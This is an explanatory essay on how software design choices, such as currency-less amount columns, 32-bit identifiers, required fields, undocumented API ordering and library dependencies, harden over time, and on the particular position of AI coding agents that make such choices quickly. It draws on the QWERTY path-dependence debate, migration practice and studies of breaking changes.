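# How software agents should weigh decisions that become harder to reverse over time

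## What it means for a software decision to become hard to reverse

Every software project depends on choices made early and seldom revisited, such as how to store the data, what requests to accept from other programs, and which outside code to build on. Most of these choices take almost no effort to change on the day they are made, but some take a great deal of work to change a year later because other things have come to rely on them. AI systems now make many of these choices. An *agent* is an AI model that uses tools to carry out a software task over many steps, largely without supervision. It reads files, writes code, runs tests and continues until the task is complete. When an agent makes one of these choices, it is hard to judge how much weight to give to future work that may never be needed.

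### An amount without a currency

Suppose a small company that sells only in the United States asks an agent to build an invoicing service. The agent creates a database table for invoices with a column called "amount". The table stores an invoice for $1,200 as 1200.00, without recording the currency. The table's declaration is part of the service's *schema*, the declared structure of its stored data, such as tables, columns and types. A *data format* is the layout of data sent in a file or message, such as which column of a spreadsheet file holds the price.

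On the first day of a project, adding a currency to an amount means changing one file. The agent declares a second column while the table is still empty, and the tests rerun in seconds.

Six months later the table holds, say, 300,000 rows. Adding a currency column is still quick, but filling it takes longer because somebody has to decide which currency each old row used. Nearly all of them are in US dollars, but in March a salesperson billed a client in Toronto in Canadian dollars and typed "CAD" into the notes because the service had no better place for it. A script that writes "USD" into every old row would give that invoice the wrong currency. The monthly revenue report is also affected because it adds up the amount column. After the first invoice in euros, it will add euros to dollars and print a plausible but wrong total without raising an error.

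Other programs now rely on the service too. A tax program and a payment-reminder tool fetch amounts through its *API*, the interface other programs use to call it. The invoicing service has become a *dependency* of the tax program, meaning outside software that the program needs in order to work. Both programs also need changes, so either everything changes on the same day or the service supports the old and new arrangements side by side for a while. In *The cost of design iteration in software engineering*, the developer who blogs as Ayende describes restructuring the stored data of deployed software as an engineering problem in its own right, because updating several terabytes without downtime is hard and users have grown used to things working in a certain way.

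Once the company ships an export button, customers download files with a date, an invoice number and an amount, and feed them into their own accounting systems. The company cannot edit those files. It does not know how many exist, or which customers have written a script that expects an amount in the third column and would fail if it found a currency code there. The company will probably keep producing the old file for years and offer a better one alongside it.

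The *switching cost* of a choice is everything it takes to replace that choice at a given time, including work by others who rely on it. *Hardening* is the rise in this cost as data, code and users come to rely on the choice. A choice has *delayed irreversibility* if people can undo it when they make it but in practice cannot undo it later. Undoing it may still be possible but unreasonable, as when a company would have to telephone every customer and offer to rewrite their scripts.

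What depends on a decision is a better guide to how hard it has become to reverse than the decision's age. In this example, switching takes about as much work at a hundred thousand rows as at a thousand, because the same script handles both. The work jumps when the first outside program reads an amount, and again when the export button ships.

The missing currency is harder to notice, prevent or undo than a deleted database, the accident people usually fear from an agent with access to real systems. The harm from a deletion shows within minutes, a permission rule could have blocked the command that caused it, and a recent backup may undo most of the damage. No single command caused the missing currency. Creating the column, writing the report and adding the export were each reasonable steps, and each passed its tests. A backup from any date contains the same numbers without a currency. Version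 control lets a team return to any earlier state of its code, but it cannot recover a fact that nobody recorded.

### Path dependence and the dispute over it

Economists call a similar pattern in markets *path dependence*, meaning that what is possible or best now depends on the order of earlier choices. Their standard example is the typewriter keyboard. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, traced the layout to Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who spent years rearranging the keys of an early machine because its typebars, the metal arms that carry the letters, jammed when two rose in quick succession. The gun maker Remington took over manufacture in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had perhaps 5,000 of these machines, and rival designs without typebars did not need the layout, so a different one could still have become standard.

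Touch typing settled the matter. It arrived late in the 1880s, and its teachers designed it for Remington's keyboard. From then on, firms bought machines that trained typists could use, and new typists learned the layout that firms already had. David attributes the result to the need for keyboards and skills to match, to costs per user that fell as the system spread, and to training that was expensive to replace. Retraining typists was becoming more expensive, while building a machine with different keys was becoming cheaper. So between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of non-typebar machines began to offer QWERTY too. The typists' training, rather than the machinery, had made the layout hard to change. Similarly, the invoicing service's own column stays fairly easy to change, and the expensive part is changing the customers' scripts.

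A general model of the process came from W. Brian Arthur, an economist then at Stanford. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, examined technologies that improve as more people adopt them, which is what economists mean by increasing returns. An earlier version, Arthur's working paper *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), sets out the mechanism. Two technologies, A and B, compete. Half of the adopters lean towards A and half towards B, and they arrive in random order. Somebody who leans towards A gets *a* + *r* × *n*<sub>A</sub> from choosing A and *b* + *r* × *n*<sub>B</sub> from choosing B, where *a* is larger than *b*, the *n*'s count earlier adopters, and *r* is what each earlier adopter adds. That person chooses A only as long as

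*n*<sub>B</sub> − *n*<sub>A</sub> < (*a* − *b*) / *r*.

If the natural preference is worth 2 and each earlier adopter adds 0.1, then once B leads by more than 20 adopters, even people who lean towards A choose B, and so does everyone after them. Which technology wins depends on who happened to choose first. In the invoicing service, the later "adopters" are the report, the tax program and the customers' scripts. Each reads the bare amount because that is what is available, and each makes it slightly more sensible for the next one to do the same.

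David and Arthur also claimed that a choice can persist even when it is the worse one. This second claim is disputed. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, reviewed typing experiments, ergonomic studies and the early competition between keyboards, and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior to its best-known rival, the Dvorak layout of the 1930s. Newer work makes QWERTY look better still, at least on the machine it came from. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, report a count of how often a typist copying Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi* would strike two neighbouring typebars in a row, which caused jams. In about 145,000 words, this happens 146 times with QWERTY and 2,358 times with Dvorak.

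The more general objection is that a path can be hard to leave without anyone having made a mistake. It may still be the best path available, or it may be worse than an alternative that nobody could have recognised at the time, which is regrettable but not an error. People make an avoidable error only when they take or keep a worse path although a better one is known and within reach. *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, by Liebowitz and Margolis, argues that this case is very hard to demonstrate. It discusses Arthur's numerical example, in which the first adopter earns 10 from technology A and 4 from B, although B pays everybody more once over thirty people use it. If adopters know these figures and expect many others to adopt, they choose B from the start, and if nobody knows the figures, nobody has made an error. Lock-in is avoidable only if somebody knows that B is better and yet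 fails to make money by getting the others to switch. The paper's history of video recorders also supports the objection, because an early lead did not last. Sony's Betamax went on sale in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years, but VHS, which had a longer playing time, outsold it within months of arriving in 1977.

This is a persuasive argument against using the keyboard as a parable of market failure, but it doesn't change the switching costs. Liebowitz and Margolis themselves treat paths that are costly to leave as common, and give the example of a firm that rightly keeps its old equipment because running it costs less than buying and running new equipment. According to the annotated reading list *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence*, a user has no reason to switch to a new technology unless the discounted gain from it exceeds the cost of switching. That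 comparison doesn't depend on whether the original choice was foolish. If the company had only ever sold to Americans, the bare number would have been a good design and just as hard to change.

The dispute also suggests that it is fair to judge an agent by the information it could have found when it made the decision. If the task gave no sign of foreign customers, the later expense is bad luck, but if the same folder of code contained a web page announcing an office in Toronto, the agent made an avoidable error. The code and the switching costs are identical in both cases, so a high switching cost cannot by itself show that the decision was poor.

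Unlike a market, a company's own software has an owner, which makes bad decisions easier to reverse. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that owners can get markets out of bad standards, because whoever owns the better technology gains by paying people to adopt it. For the first six months, the company controls the table, the report and the programs that read from it, and can order any change worth making. It doesn't control its customers' scripts, so from the export onwards its position is more like that of a typewriter maker trying to change the keyboard after typists across the country have trained on it.

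### One-way and two-way doors

People who build software rarely use the term "path dependence" and talk instead about one-way and two-way doors. In Amazon's 2015 shareholder letter, its founder Jeff Bezos defined one-way doors as decisions that are irreversible or nearly so, and two-way doors as decisions that people can change later. He recommended slow deliberation and wide consultation for one-way doors, and a quick decision by one person or a small group for two-way doors, which he took to be the large majority. He worried mainly that big companies use the slow procedure for everything and stop inventing. In a footnote, he wrote that companies that make the opposite mistake, habitually rushing through one-way doors, go extinct before they get large. The following year's letter, *Jeff, what does Day 2 look like?*, added that most decisions need only about 70% of the information people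 would like to have, provided they quickly recognise and correct the bad ones.

Under the scheme, an agent labels a decision once, when making it, and on day one "two-way" is the right label for the bare amount. The agent should then decide fast and move on. But deciding fast works because somebody will notice a bad result and reverse the choice while that is still easy, and the company sees no bad result as long as its customers pay in dollars. The first sign of trouble is the first foreign invoice. By then the rows, the report and perhaps the exported files exist, so the company learns that the choice was wrong only after it has become hard to reverse.

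The slow procedure does not fit either, because an agent building even a modest service makes hundreds of choices that could become hard to reverse, such as the type of an identifier, the time zone of a date, or the spelling of a status code. Most of them will never matter, and consulting on each would cause the paralysis that Bezos warned about.

Some software decisions are easy to reverse at first but become harder to reverse over time. *Two-way doors sometimes lock behind you*, a blog post by fffej, gives the example of a monitoring system, which a team can replace at will until it has a huge stack of dashboards and alerts in a query language that no other product supports. At Google, Abseil's *Performance Tip of the Week #87* contrasts configuration flags, which a central team can roll back, with new APIs, which can be harder to reverse. It suggests restricting who may use a new library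 at first, so that undoing it remains manageable. The restriction doesn't change the library's design, but it slows the rate at which the decision becomes harder to reverse.

A useful label for a choice like the bare amount includes when it applies. The choice is two-way until another program reads the column, and nearly one-way once customers hold files. Economists call the value of keeping such a choice open its *option value* and have ways of calculating it. Even without a calculation, a team that names the event that will make the choice hard to reverse knows when to review it.

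### Why the agent's position is different

Human programmers also leave out currencies, because they work to deadlines, change jobs and forget. The agent's situation differs from theirs only in degree, but it does so in several ways at once.

When a team spends a week designing a billing table, someone from sales may mention Canadian customers before the design is finished. An agent can write the table, the API and the first report within an hour, settling dozens of details by taking the most common default. If one of those defaults is to record every amount in US dollars, nobody has weighed that choice against an alternative, and a supervisor may never have had a chance to object.

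A software agent often loses much of its context between sessions unless someone saves it. The context is the text the model can see while it works, including the request, the files it has read, and its own earlier reasoning. Suppose an agent takes a shortcut early in a project and assumes that all amounts are in dollars. The agent that adds an export button in month seven finds a column called "amount" and a good deal of working code that treats it as dollars. It has no memory of the shortcut, so it would naturally assume the company wants the code to work this way. A programmer who had stayed on the project might have recognized the problem. A line in the project's notes ("amounts assume USD; revisit before any export") would give the agent the same warning, but only if the agent wrote it in the first session and reads it in the later one.

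Finally, people usually grade an agent's work before the consequences of its decisions appear. In a text on Abseil, Google engineers cite an early definition of software engineering as "the multiperson development of multiversion programs" and conclude that time and people distinguish it from programming. The usual test of an agent leaves out both. It sets one task, runs checks on the result and discards the code, although some newer benchmarks do make agents build on their earlier code. The invoicing service would pass the usual test with or without a currency column, but the version with the column takes slightly longer to write.

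## Why database schemas and file formats become hard to change

Most of what makes a schema hard to change lies outside the schema. A courier firm's agent might create a table of parcels with a free-text "status" column. On the first day, replacing the free text with a short list of fixed codes would mean editing one line.

### What builds up around a table

Data often accumulates before anyone settles its structure. If drivers can type any delivery status they like, they will enter "delivered", "Delivered", "dlvd", "RTS" for return to sender, and "left w/ no. 14". Switching to fixed codes a year later requires a *migration*, which means moving existing data from an old structure to a new one, and somebody has to decide what each entry meant. *Baseline* (2025), a paper on versioning data, points out that the need for a new structure often appears after data has been added, although textbooks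 teach people to get the structure right first. People then move the data with one-off programs. The paper's example is a table of orders that repeats the customer's name and address on every row. A script could collect the distinct names and addresses into a new customers table, give each customer an identifier, copy it into the orders and drop the old columns. But it would record a customer who moved house between two orders as two customers.

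Queries then come to depend on how people happened to spell things. The firm's weekly report counts rows whose status contains "delivered", until someone notices that this also matches "undelivered" and adds an exception. Other dependents are harder to find because they sit outside the folder the agent is editing. *Agent-Safe Database Migrations with Expand-Contract and Rollback Checkpoints* (2026), a post on an engineer's blog, describes an agent that renames a column, updates the application and moves on, while background workers, older builds still in use, analysts' queries and the procedure for undoing a release all rely on the old name. The newsletter ByteByteGo also lists messages queued before the program that now reads them existed, and eighteen-month-old phone apps that people still use. Backups keep the old structure too, so restoring a March backup in November means running every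 later migration again.

Undocumented meanings are the hardest part of a database to migrate. At one depot, "done" might mean that the driver has loaded the parcel, while at another it means that the customer has it. If only the two supervisors know this, no script can separate the two kinds of row after they leave. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026), a paper on long-term memory for AI systems, recommends marking values that a migration cannot recover as explicit unknowns. A plausible guess would look tidier, but it would hide the gap from everyone who reads the table later.

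The firm can rewrite its own rows, however tedious the work, but it can't reach the status files it e-mails to retailers every night, just as it can't reach the invoicing service's exports. *Schema Evolution in Interactive Programming Systems* (2024) describes a milder case inside one organisation, where an accounting department keeps its own copy of the data under a different version of the schema. The paper calls for tools that convert data in both directions, so that neither side has to give up its version. Colleagues who share a system could use such a tool, but a retailer who pastes the nightly file into a spreadsheet probably won't.

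### Old readers and new writers

Old and new programs run side by side for a while, and old files outlast both, so each program may encounter records that the other wrote. O'Reilly's textbook chapter *Encoding and Evolution* calls a change *backward compatible* if newer code can read what older code wrote, and *forward compatible* if older code can read what newer code wrote.

Suppose a delivery firm's drivers use a phone app that sends the firm's server a parcel number and a time for each delivery. A new version also sends the name of whoever signed.

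| | Record from the old app | Record from the new app |
|---|---|---|
| Old server | Reads it as before | Has to ignore the signer's name (forward compatibility) |
| New server | Has to manage without a signer's name (backward compatibility) | Reads everything |

Backward compatibility is usually easier than forward compatibility, because whoever writes the new server can look up the old format. Forward compatibility depends on code written before the signer's name was added to the format. If the old server rejects any record with an unexpected field, the firm has to replace the server before any driver updates the app.

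Confluent, which sells data-streaming software, lists the changes each kind of compatibility allows. For backward compatibility, a team may remove any field but add only optional ones, while for forward compatibility it may add any field but remove only optional ones. A team that needs both can add or remove only optional fields, so the initial choice of whether to make a field optional matters more than it first seems.

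### Field numbers and required fields

Protocol Buffers is a format that Google uses to exchange and store records. A developer declares each field with a type, a name and a number, and the encoded record identifies the field by its number. According to Protocol Buffers' *Language Guide (proto 3)*, developers cannot change that number once the record type is in use. Renumbering a field amounts to deleting it and creating a new one.

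Reusing a deleted field's number is worse. Suppose field 7 held the customer's phone number, a developer deleted it, and a year later somebody uses 7 for a note to print on the label. If a program then reprocesses an old record from a log, it prints the phone number on the label, and no error appears because both fields hold text. The guide lists leaked personal data and corrupted data as possible results, and calls a parsing error the best case. Developers should therefore put a deleted field's number on a reserved list, so that the compiler reports an error if anyone reuses it. Protocol Buffers' *Proto Best Practices* applies the rule even to fields that nobody seems to use, since an old record may survive in a log.

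Earlier versions of the format also let developers mark a field as *required*, so that parsing failed if it was missing. The third version dropped this option. The *FAQ* for Cap'n Proto, a rival format, explains the problem with a story about two servers. Their developers decide that a required field is obsolete, make it optional, update both servers and test them together. In production, the messages also pass through a message bus, a shared program that routes them, which is still running an older build. The bus needs only the address on each message, but its parser checks the whole message for required fields. It rejects messages without the field, along with everything else in the same batch, and unrelated servers begin to fail. The FAQ says similar failures happened at Google "many times".

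The test missed the problem because it ran with the newest version of the bus. To remove the field safely, the developers would have had to find and update every program that parsed the message, including those that never looked at the field.

An old program that doesn't recognise the field for the signer's name should still keep it when it reads a record, corrects the time and saves the record again. Protocol Buffers preserves unrecognised fields in its binary format, but the program loses them if it converts the record to JSON, a common text format, or copies it field by field.

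### Changing a column in reversible steps

The usual way to change a live database, called *expand and contract*, is to add the new structure beside the old one, move everything across, and only then remove the old one. For the courier's statuses, the steps would be as follows.

1. Add an empty column, "status_code". Existing programs carry on, and undoing the step means dropping an empty column.
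2. Release code that writes both columns. Wait until every program that writes only the old one has stopped, because each of them keeps leaving gaps.
3. Backfill, which means filling in the new column for old rows, a few thousand at a time. The script turns "dlvd" into DELIVERED and "RTS" into RETURNED, and enters UNKNOWN where nobody can tell.
4. Switch reads to the new column, one program at a time. The old column is still up to date, so a program that misbehaves can go back to it.
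5. Stop writing the old column, wait a few weeks and drop it.

Once the firm drops the old column, going back to the old schema loses data. Until then, the firm can fill any gaps in the column from the codes, even if it has stopped writing to it. Afterwards, a row that once read "left w/ no. 14" contains only DELIVERED, so the firm can't tell a customer who rings where the parcel is. A backup may still hold the old text, but the firm would have to restore it separately and copy the column across by parcel number.

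The method takes several releases over several weeks, plus code whose only purpose is to keep two columns in sync. A migration that stops halfway is a particular risk with agents, because an agent may finish the fourth step in one session and start the next with two status columns and no note about which to trust.

A firm can use a shorter procedure to change a format when the messages pass only between its own programs. In *Safety of retroactive unionization*, Kenton Varda describes the procedure for Cap'n Proto, the format he created. The firm adds the new variant to the format without using it, updates every component that receives it, and then starts sending it. This works because the format has to stay compatible only with the components now in production. The owner of a public format cannot tell when the last old reader is out of use, so the Protocol Buffers guide advises against changes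 that depend on a careful rollout if people outside the organisation use the schema.

### When the identifiers run out

Some design choices cause no trouble for years and then cause an outage. Databases commonly number their rows, and a 32-bit column can count up to 2,147,483,647. Basecamp, a project-management service, adds a row to its events table whenever someone posts a message or updates a to-do list. In November 2018 the table reached the limit. According to Basecamp (2018), customers could view their work but not change it from 7:21 in the morning until 12:11. They lost no data. The product's uptime since launch fell from 99.998% to 99.978%.

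Basecamp fixed the problem by widening the column to 64 bits, which raised the limit to about nine quintillion. According to the company's technology chief, quoted in Ojeda's *On handling outages*, the team took half of its database copies offline, ran a three-hour migration, brought them back and then started on the other half.

On the first day, the same change would have meant declaring a different type for the column. The wider identifier uses four more bytes per row, which would have come to about 8.6 gigabytes by the time the narrow column ran out, plus more wherever an index or another table repeats the number. That extra storage is minor compared with five hours in which no customer could add new work. Ruby on Rails, the programming framework that grew out of Basecamp, had made the wide identifier its default in 2017, but Basecamp had not updated its existing tables to match. Its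 engineers were already widening the column when it filled up, but they had misjudged how quickly the remaining numbers were running out.

A table that gains a thousand rows a day would take almost 5,900 years to run out of 32-bit identifiers. At a million rows a day it would take just under six years, and at ten million about seven months. An agent cannot know how fast a table will grow when it creates it, but a wider identifier column adds so little overhead that the agent hardly needs to know.

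Let's Encrypt, which issues free security certificates for websites, had a failure similar to Basecamp's. It reports in *2019.11.17 Autoincrement maxed out* (2019) that it could issue no certificates between 14:03 and 19:31 UTC on 17 November because an auxiliary table had run out of primary keys, the numbers that identify its rows. Some people who kept retrying then hit a limit on requests, although they had received no certificates, and staff had to adjust the stored timestamps so that these people could try again.

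Both organisations could repair their own tables, but an identifier is harder to widen once other people's programs use it. If a retailer's program still reads parcel numbers as 32-bit integers through Protocol Buffers, it discards the high-order bits of any larger number. It would then read parcel 4,294,967,301 as parcel 5, which belongs to somebody else.

### Which early choices harden first

The order in this table is based on reasoning about how each mistake loses information, not on measured repair costs. Parts of the order could easily be reversed for a particular business.

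| Choice | When it starts to harden | What drives it |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion policy | At the first deletion | Erasing a row may destroy the only copy |
| Time zones | At the first row from a second zone, or when the clocks first go back | A local time without a zone can mean two different moments |
| Identifiers | When the first number leaves the database | Labels, links and partners' records repeat it |
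| Text encoding | When two programs first disagree about it | A bad conversion can replace letters for good |
| Money | At the first amount in a second currency | Nobody recorded the currency, as in the invoicing service |
| Nullability (whether a column may be empty) | As programs come to rely on the answer | Readers fail on a gap, or writers invent a value to fill it |

Deletion comes first because a firm that only marks rows as deleted can still erase them next year, but it cannot bring them back once they are erased. If it keeps everything, though, personal data gradually spreads into backups and exports that are difficult to clean.

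Nullability comes last because most of the damage occurs only once other programs use the data, though a careless choice can lose information from the start. *Proto Best Practices* warns that a required field may force somebody, four years later, to enter an empty string or a zero for something that no longer applies. After that, a zero may be a real value or a placeholder. The third version of Protocol Buffers can also make zeros ambiguous, because it doesn't transmit a zero in a simple field unless a developer has marked the field as optional. Without that marking, a reader cannot tell whether the sender entered zero or nothing.

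A team can make several of the safer choices without predicting its future needs. *Proto Best Practices* recommends a standard money type that includes the currency, a timestamp that does not depend on a time zone, and a list of named values instead of a true-or-false field wherever a third state might be needed. It also recommends separate record types for storage and for communication with other programs, even if the two start out almost identical. The team then has to maintain the translation between them, but it can later change how it stores data without disrupting its clients.

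### How language models design and migrate schemas

Language models reproduce the tables of a reference database design far more reliably than the details. In *How well do LLMs comprehend and design relational database schemata?*, Chakrabarti, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave five models written requirements for 757 databases and compared the results with reference designs. They used F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a model omits parts of the reference or adds parts of its own. The best scores were 0.60 for tables, 0.25 for data types and nullability together, and 0.26 for foreign keys, the declared links between tables.

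These numbers make the models look worse than they are, because the scoring counts a sound alternative design as an error and the requirements left a lot out. In another part of the study, one model described an existing schema in words and a second model rebuilt it from the description. On one collection, the foreign-key score was 0.228 when GPT-5.4-mini wrote short summaries and 0.909 when it was told to write exhaustive descriptions. So models can declare the links when the description states them explicitly. Ordinary requirements seldom give that much detail, so an agent falls back on habit for decisions such as whether a column may be empty.

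Koh, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Normalize Databases?*, tested a narrower skill, *normalizing* a schema, which means splitting its tables so that each fact is stored in one place. This requires knowing the dependencies between facts, such as a depot determining its phone number. Four open-weight models averaged 0.341 out of 1 when given the dependencies and asked for a single repair, and 0.205 when they had to fix everything and work out the dependencies from sample rows and business rules. In the second setting, only about 45% of the splits kept enough information to reconstruct the original table. The models also split more than half of the schemas that needed no change. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, so current systems may do considerably better, but a needless split creates a lot of work when the table already holds data.

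Newer models still miss rules that the schema omits. In *When the Application Layer Is Disposable*, Kalumin and Deshpande (2026) used a university database with six unwritten rules, such as a limit of five students per adviser and no duplicate e-mail addresses across three tables. They made 60 requests to Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra for database commands to make specific changes. None of the commands included any checks. No model could have guessed the limit of five, though the risk of duplicate identifiers was more obvious. When the prompt stated the rules, 40 of 60 responses gave commands that silently skipped changes that would break a rule, so the calling program could easily treat the data as saved. Another 15 raised an error, four had no check and one was empty.

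Kalumin and Deshpande conclude that the database itself should enforce such rules, because agents increasingly write code for one task and throw it away. The Cap'n Proto FAQ recommends checking in application code instead, based on experience with required fields. The two recommendations are compatible because a firm can relax a rule in its own database in one place, whereas every program that parsed a Protocol Buffers message carried its own copy of the required-field check.

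The evidence on migration itself is thinner. In *AptMQL-Bench* (2026), agents move data from SQLite, which stores tables, to MongoDB, which stores nested documents. An agent may overlook some columns of a wide table, or decide that a table is obsolete and leave it out. The remedy is a script that looks for every source value in the new database and flags those without a match. A reviewer then works through the flagged values with the agent until the agent has accounted for every table. A backfill should get the same check before anyone drops the old column. *Does a Self-Learning Migration Agent Learn?* (2026) tested agents on converting Oracle databases to PostgreSQL and found that a program that copied the nearest known example beat every system based on a language model. Such work is repetitive, so a good score may reveal little about judgment.

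Agents do much better on tests of whether software works today. Supabase (2026), a company that hosts databases, reported in July that Opus 5 and Kimi K3 passed all of its building tasks, with one retry allowed. That result doesn't show how well the same agents would handle later migrations, and even tests that make an agent extend its own application can leave out stored data. *EvoWeb* (Nukrai, Alon and colleagues, 2026) has agents add features to web applications over ten successive requests, and it puts any data that a test needs into the request itself. This keeps the tests clean, but it also means that an agent could pass after a schema change that would have corrupted a year of customers' records.

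## Why published interfaces and dependencies become hard to change

Unlike the owner of a database, who can at least look at every row before changing the schema, the owner of a published API cannot look inside the programs that call it and often learns what they relied on only when one of them fails.

Suppose an agent builds an appointments service for a dental practice. The API returns the day's remaining appointments, and the agent neither sorts them nor documents their order. The database happens to return rows in the order the receptionist entered them. The receptionist fills each day from the morning onwards, so the list comes out sorted by time. Somebody then writes a waiting-room display that shows the first three entries as the next patients. A year later, another agent adds an index to speed up a search, and the database begins returning rows by patient number. The display now shows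 the wrong names, even though the API still works as documented.

### Hyrum's law

Hyrum Wright, a Google engineer, kept running into this problem during the years he spent changing code that many other teams used. *Hyrum's law*, as Abseil states it, is that once an API has enough users, each of its observable behaviours will have somebody depending on it, whatever the owner promised. This includes speed, so if a request has always taken a fiftieth of a second, somebody will write a program that gives up after a tenth of a second.

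The order of items in a list is a common case. Java's HashMap, a structure for looking up values by key, comes with a written warning that the order of its contents may change, but in practice it stays the same for years at a time. *Hash ordering and Hyrum's Law*, an engineer's 2021 blog post, describes what happens when a large company moves to a version of Java that changes the order. Thousands of places in the code may depend on the old order, mostly by accident. Some programmers had written tests that required a particular order, and others had put setup code into one test that always happened to run first.

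The company could have reported each fault to the team responsible, but it would have had to do this again at the next upgrade. JUnit, a Java testing tool with the same problem, made the old order official. The company instead made the order random on every run, so that faulty code failed at once and nobody could rely on the order again. But Abseil reports that some programs use a random order as a crude source of random numbers and would break if the order became fixed. On the first day, the dental service could have sorted its list by time and documented the order in a line or two.

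Error messages also become hard to change when programs have no other way to tell one error from another. *net/http* (sslavic, 2019), a request to the developers of the Go programming language, concerns one such message. When an upload exceeded a server's size limit, Go's web package returned a plain error with the text "http: request body too large". Programmers who wanted to handle that error specifically had to compare the text, so even a small improvement to the wording could have broken working servers. Go's developers accepted a proposal for a distinct error type in December 2021, almost three years after the request, but programs written before then may still compare the text.

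### What a version number predicts

A *breaking change* is a change to an interface or format that makes existing users' code or data stop working. *Semantic versioning* is a convention for announcing such changes through three-part version numbers. In version 4.2.5 of a library (a package of reusable code), 4 is the major number, 2 the minor and 5 the patch. The owner raises the patch number for a bug fix, the minor number for a new feature that leaves existing clients working, and the major number for anything that may break them. If the major number is zero, compatibility between releases isn't guaranteed.

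If Hyrum's law holds, even a bug fix can break somebody's code, so an owner who labels a release a patch is estimating what clients rely on. In *Breaking Bad?*, Ochoa, Degueule and colleagues (2021) checked how good these estimates are on Maven Central, the main public store of Java libraries. They compared 119,879 pairs of consecutive releases up to 2018, using a program that searched the compiled files for 31 kinds of breaking change, such as a removed method. They included only libraries with at least one outside client and ignored any part that its owners had marked as unstable. They then drew random samples from 293,817 client projects and checked whether each sampled project would fail if it moved to the library's next release.

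| Type of release | Releases with a breaking change | Sampled clients that would break |
|---|---|---|
| Major | 61.8% | 11.7% |
| Minor | 37.9% | 7.8% |
| Patch | 14.6% | 5.0% |
| Below version 1.0 | 26.7% | 16.8% |

The study found that 20.1% of minor and patch releases contained a breaking change. Few clients were affected, because most of the changes were to code that no client used. For somebody deciding whether to accept a minor or patch release, this figure is more useful than the study's headline figure, that 83.4% of upgrades comply with semantic versioning. The headline figure counts every major release and every release below 1.0 as compliant, because the convention allows those to break anything.

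A patch release is a little under half as likely to break a client as a major release, so the version label is informative. But small risks add up: if each patch release had an independent 5% chance of breaking a project, a project that accepted twenty of them would have about a 64% chance of at least one break.

Library owners have become more careful. Ochoa and colleagues found that the share of minor and patch releases with a breaking change fell from 67.7% in 2005 to 16.0% in 2018. An earlier study of Maven Central had found breaking changes in about 36% of both major and minor releases, but Ochoa and colleagues used stricter filters and a more accurate program to detect them. A recent review, *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (2026), calls version numbers unreliable, partly based on figures that match those of the earlier study.

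The review's stronger evidence comes from npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. Of 64 breaking changes that caused actual failures, 61 arrived in releases not labelled as major. Projects often install minor and patch releases automatically and put off major ones, so the failures they run into will tend to come from releases they thought were safe. The figure therefore doesn't mean that most minor releases are dangerous.

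Ochoa and colleagues tested only whether an old client was still structurally compatible with the new library. Their program would not have detected the dental service's change, because the service still returned the same data, only in a different order. Such changes in behaviour are common. A study cited in *Who Broke Me?* (2026) found that they made up 68.1% of the breaking changes that npm maintainers themselves flagged. Another study cited there found that changed default settings in Scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, affected 35% of the clients examined. In *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers*, Ferdous, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) found potential breaking changes in 3.45% of agents' patches and 7.40% of people's, but they also used structural checks, which miss changes in behaviour.

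### Deprecation and the move to Python 3

An owner can make a breaking change less disruptive by first *deprecating* the old part of the interface, which means marking it as outdated, naming a replacement and keeping both working for a while. Deprecation resembles the expand-and-contract method for databases, except that the owner cannot switch clients to the replacement for them.

The warning also reaches only people who install the release that contains it. *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* cites a finding that projects ignore 69% of new releases of the Apache libraries they directly depend on. Waiting makes the eventual upgrade harder. According to Abseil, a project's first big upgrade is painful because the code has accumulated hidden assumptions, the engineers have never done such an upgrade, and they face several years of changes at once. Some companies then decide never to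 upgrade again. Maintainers may then have to *backport* fixes, or copy them into old releases. *An Overview and Catalogue of Dependency Challenges in Open Source Software* (2024) notes that backporting may be the only way to get a fix to people who cannot yet accept the breaking changes released alongside it.

The move from Python 2 to Python 3 is a well-known example of the trouble a breaking change can cause. Python 3.0 came out in December 2008, and its developers said openly that it would break existing programs. Some breaks were easy to notice, because the old way of printing a line now caused a syntax error. Other changes gave different results without any error. Dividing 7 by 2 gave 3 in Python 2 but gives 3.5 in Python 3, so a program that split seven patients between two waiting rooms could assign 3.5 to each. Python 3 also separated text from raw bytes, so programmers had to work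 out which of the two each old string was meant to be, and often nobody had recorded it.

Users could tell from the version number that Python 3 would break existing code, but the move was still slow because a Python 3 program cannot import a library that works only in Python 2. An application had to wait for every library it used, and library maintainers had little reason to hurry while most of their users were still on Python 2. In 2012, the developers restored Python 2's notation for Unicode text in Python 3.3, which made it easier to write code that ran under both versions. They had planned to end support for Python 2 in 2015, but in 2014 they moved the date to 2020. Support ended on 1 January 2020, eleven years after Python 3.0 appeared.

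### How a dependency spreads through a project

An API becomes hard to change because other people use it, and a dependency does because the project itself keeps using it. Calls to the dependency are only the most visible part of that use.

Say the dental service needs repeat visits, such as a check-up every six months, and the agent installs a calendar library to handle them. At first one file calls the library. After half a year, 60 files contain 140 calls, which are tedious to change but still within the practice's control. The library's functions also return a "Recurrence" object that other functions accept, pass on and take apart, so code that never calls the library directly now relies on how that object numbers the days of the week.

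The library becomes harder to replace when an agent uses its export function to store repeat visits in the database as text that only this library can read. Another agent adds the same text to the API, and a company that makes a reminder app for patients writes code to interpret it. To replace the library now, the practice would have to convert its stored rows and persuade the app company to change its program. If the first agent had stored ordinary dates and an interval in months, neither the database nor the API would have depended on the library.

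A library also has its own dependencies. Suppose the calendar library needs version 2 of a time-zone package and the text-messaging library needs version 3. A Python project normally cannot install both versions, so the practice has to keep an older release of the text-messaging library until the calendar library supports version 3, although it chose neither version of the time-zone package.

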